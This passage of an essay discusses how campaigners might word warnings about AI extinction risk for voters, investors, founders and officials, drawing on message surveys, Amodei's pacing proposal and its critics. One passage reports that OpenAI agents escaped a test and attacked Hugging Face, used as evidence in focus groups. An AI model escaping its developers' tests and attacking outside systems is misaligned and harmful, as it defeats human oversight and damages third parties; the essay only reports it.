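Another approach is to stop talking about extinction to the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise in their own lives. A speaker who does this states none of the five premises, because people can worry about a child's chatbot without imagining an AI that could overpower humanity.

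An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. This kept participants from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs scored best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the exact words. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

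Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor result: people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and remember things better when they can relate them to themselves. The researchers drew these ideas from work on other subjects and say they have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their test also measured only which message people preferred, so a message that came last could still persuade many people. The test took place eleven months before the burst of extinction warnings in September 2026. But Jain reported that even in the middle of that year, most voters who expected extinction didn't name AI as a main issue.

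Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Independent audits and safety tests before release could protect teenagers from a harmful chatbot, and inspectors could later use the same powers to look for signs that a model might escape control. Air quality, wildlife and energy were also separate issues before people grouped them as "the environment". They admit that this might not happen, since politicians could set an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

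The two best themes differ greatly in how well they advertise AGI. A warning that chatbots harm children gives nobody a reason to build it, but an investor who hears that AI will take people's jobs can infer that it can do work companies now pay wages for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. A figure that large makes sense only if AI can do a great deal of paid work. So the warning about jobs, which moved the public most, may also be one of the most attractive to investors.

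### A warning with a speed limit attached

A speaker can also pair the warning with a specific act of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones.

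Amodei does not deny any of the five premises outright. He thinks people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Officials in Washington and Beijing could both take that as a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

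Amodei tries to prevent one misunderstanding of Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its strategy of leading the industry to encourage rivals to copy its safety practices. He explains that this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. His greatest frustration with Amodei's essays is that they open with AI's great potential.

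This kind of warning is useful mainly because of what the speaker gives up. A company that delays its own product shows its rivals that it might hold back, which no description of disaster can do. That could lower q, the probability a listener assigns to a rival building AGI. But the sacrifice has to be large enough to notice, and several critics thought Anthropic's was too small.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small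 would take many years and therefore require a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research immediately to show China that America was serious, and would resume it, as slowly as possible, only if China refused a deal.

Investors weren't alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. A few hours of trading can't show whether investors expected the delay to cost little or liked the prospect of rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

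### One warning, rewritten four ways

Suppose a speaker begins with a plain warning: "AI may soon be powerful enough to take control of the world from humanity." This asserts premise 1 and little else. The speaker could rewrite it in each of the four ways:

- **Everyone dies:** "If any company or country builds an AI that powerful with today's methods, it will kill everyone, including its builders."
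- **Trojan horse:** "Countries are hurrying to bring powerful AI inside their walls. It may be treasure or it may be an army, and nobody can yet tell which."
- **Present harms:** "AI companies are putting people out of work and selling chatbots that can harm children."
- **Restraint:** "AI may soon be powerful enough to take control of the world. Every company should have to wait 90 days before using a new leading model to build the next one."

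The table gives a conclusion each listener could reasonably draw. These are untested guesses based on what such people have said and done.

| Version | Founder | Investor | Voter | Security official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | It can be done, and soon, so I should do it first | This technology is worth more than I thought | This is frightening, but what can I do? | Whoever has this could defeat us |
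| Everyone dies | I need better methods than today's | A ban would cost me money | Either ban it or ignore these people | A rival's project could kill us, and the rival too |
| Trojan horse | I will look inside before I open it | There may be treasure | Our leaders may be making a mistake | We can't trust our own system yet |
| Present harms | I should fix the product | AI can replace wages, but lawsuits may follow | This could affect my family | This is a matter for another department |
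| Restraint | I can afford to wait if my rivals must | AI is advancing fast enough to need a speed limit | I can ask my representative for this | Will China wait as well? |

The wording about present harms is probably best for the voter and worst for the security official, who learns nothing from it about losing control of AI. "Everyone dies" works better for the official than for the voter, who may find it absurd. An official who believes it has a reason to talk to the Chinese government, which would be in danger from its own AGI project.

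None of the versions deals fully with a founder like Sam Altman, who already believed that AI could kill everyone when he proposed OpenAI. Only the restraint version covers what rivals would do, and a founder would still need to believe that someone could enforce the rule.

### What the message tests measured

No published test appears to have measured both how dangerous a warning makes AI seem and how much it makes people want to have AI first. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to act, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask about beating a rival in their experiments.

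The research company Engagious came closer to such a wording in the summer of 2026, when it tested messages about AI on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and disasters that had seemed like guesswork became plausible to them.

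An account of a real escape is promising because it gives listeners evidence against premise 2, namely that one of the most advanced companies could not direct its own system. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and used different sessions in the second round, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The most relevant reaction Engagious noticed came from some conservative men, who feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they wanted China to stop more than they wanted to beat it.

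*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed people in nine countries, found that those who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its use by the military, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people may call AI risky simply because they think it is important. That would be very close to hearing that AI is dangerous and inferring that it is worth having. However, people who worry about hostile countries might both fear AI and want their own military to have it, and the survey did not give anyone a warning to react to.

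A proper test would randomly assign people to read the plain warning, one of the four rewritten versions, or an article about an ordinary AI product. Participants would then say how likely they think a disaster is, how much a country would gain by having AGI first, whether anyone could control it, and whether a rival will build it anyway. They would also say whether their own country should speed up. Asking these questions separately would show which premise each wording had changed.

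The participants should then play for real money, because stating an opinion risks nothing. Researchers could borrow the two-player game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which people choose between safe and unsafe development. A good wording would raise participants' estimates of the danger without raising the number of unsafe choices. A week later, the researchers could ask what participants remembered, to see whether they retained AGI's power longer than its danger.

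If 20% of people who read the ordinary article wanted their country to speed up, detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100 people in each of the six groups, or 6,600 in all. Engineers, investors and former officials matter more but are much harder to recruit. With 100 of them in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 18 percentage points or more.

### What a speaker can't control

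A speaker who avoids mentioning AGI's power can still reveal it through the rules they propose. People don't usually propose limits on abilities a technology lacks, so an investor who hears of a rule against using new models to build their successors will infer that the models are already good at it. Similarly, if a campaigner talks only about chatbots and children but asks for inspections of the largest data centres, an intelligent official will wonder what the inspectors are looking for.

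Most people also hear a warning secondhand. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* calls one summary of Amodei's long January 2026 essay "slop" and mentions that it had 3 million views. Shortening a warning can occasionally help. Lotz's (2026) headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, emphasizes restraint, and the article leaves out the hope of curing diseases. But a speaker can't count on that, so each sentence of a warning should be safe to quote alone. "The people who build it could not control it" meets this standard, but "AI could defeat every army on earth" fails because it advertises the prize.

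Opponents can also change what the words mean, as Donald Trump did when he renamed AI "super intelligence". A description of the thing itself, such as "AI that can escape human control", would be harder to twist.

A speaker's position in the race affects what listeners infer. Karpf points out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning. Listeners may suspect that the leading company wants to protect its lead, and rewording the warning would not remove that suspicion.

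Companies also demonstrate AI's power every day through their products. A speaker who avoids the subject gives up the chance to explain why that power is dangerous.

### The honesty objection

Choosing words for their effect on the listener can look like manipulation. If people who fear extinction talk about jobs because that message tests better, they may be misleading the voters they recruit, depending on whether they hide their other beliefs or state them openly.

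A campaigner who opens with the harm to children from chatbots, and readily explains her fear of extinction when asked, is choosing an emphasis. She is hiding a belief if she denies the fear or dodges the question. It also matters whether the rule she wants would help with the harm she describes. A parent who signs a petition for independent safety tests gets some protection for a child even if the campaigner has a second reason for wanting the tests. But if the campaigner knows the rule would do nothing for children, she is using the parent to get something she wants for other reasons.

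Speakers can also mislead by claiming too much certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly say "everyone dies" because they believe it, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic could not if he puts the chance somewhat above 10%. Most researchers couldn't honestly say it either. Grace told Time's readers that in her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is far from certainty. Exaggeration can also weaken later warnings, because people who expect the next model to kill them will probably stop listening when it doesn't.

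A speaker who thinks someone might control AGI would mislead just as much by saying it offers its owner nothing. Amodei plainly believes in the benefits. He wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz can fairly ask him to begin with something else, but Amodei would be hiding a belief if he never mentioned the cures.

A harder objection is that honesty may not deserve so much weight if the wrong words could help cause extinction. Someone who thought a lie would prevent a race might feel obliged to tell it. But the lie would probably fail. Founders and security officials have their own experts who can see what AI can do, and if they catch a speaker hiding its value, they will be harder to convince of its danger. Any agreement to slow down would also depend on countries believing each other's scientists. Speakers can still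 be honest without publishing everything. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, kept the details of the cryptographic weaknesses secret but didn't pretend there were none.

Speakers have good reason to say plainly that the prize may be real. The listeners most likely to race already think so, and they may be more inclined to trust a speaker who admits it. The admission also lets the speaker get to the real disagreement, whether anyone could keep control of AGI. And it can make restraint more attractive, since people who know of both the danger and the prize have a reason to proceed carefully instead of giving up. Waiting still hurts people who are old or ill now, and an honest speaker should say that too.

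The risk is that someone who had never thought about the prize will start to want it, as Karnofsky's friend did. This risk may be small among ordinary voters. Engagious also tested a script full of promises about health, food and economic growth, and participants didn't believe many of them. The risk is greater with rich or powerful listeners who are new to the subject, so a speaker has good reason to start with the problem of control when talking to them.

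A candid warning might go like this: "AGI could make its owner immensely rich and powerful. Nobody yet knows how to make it obey, and if it doesn't, its owner will lose everything along with the rest of us. America and China should both hold off on building it until each can check what the other is doing and scientists can show that people would stay in control." The speaker acknowledges that AGI could bring wealth and power, says that nobody can yet satisfy premises 2 and 4, and proposes a way to deal with the rival.

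In the earlier model, a listener who accepts both the part about power and the part about control expects to lose 65 by racing. If the proposed agreement also cuts the chance that the rival builds AGI from 50% to 10%, the expected loss from racing grows to 213. That reduction depends on inspectors and treaties, which a speaker can ask for but can't supply.
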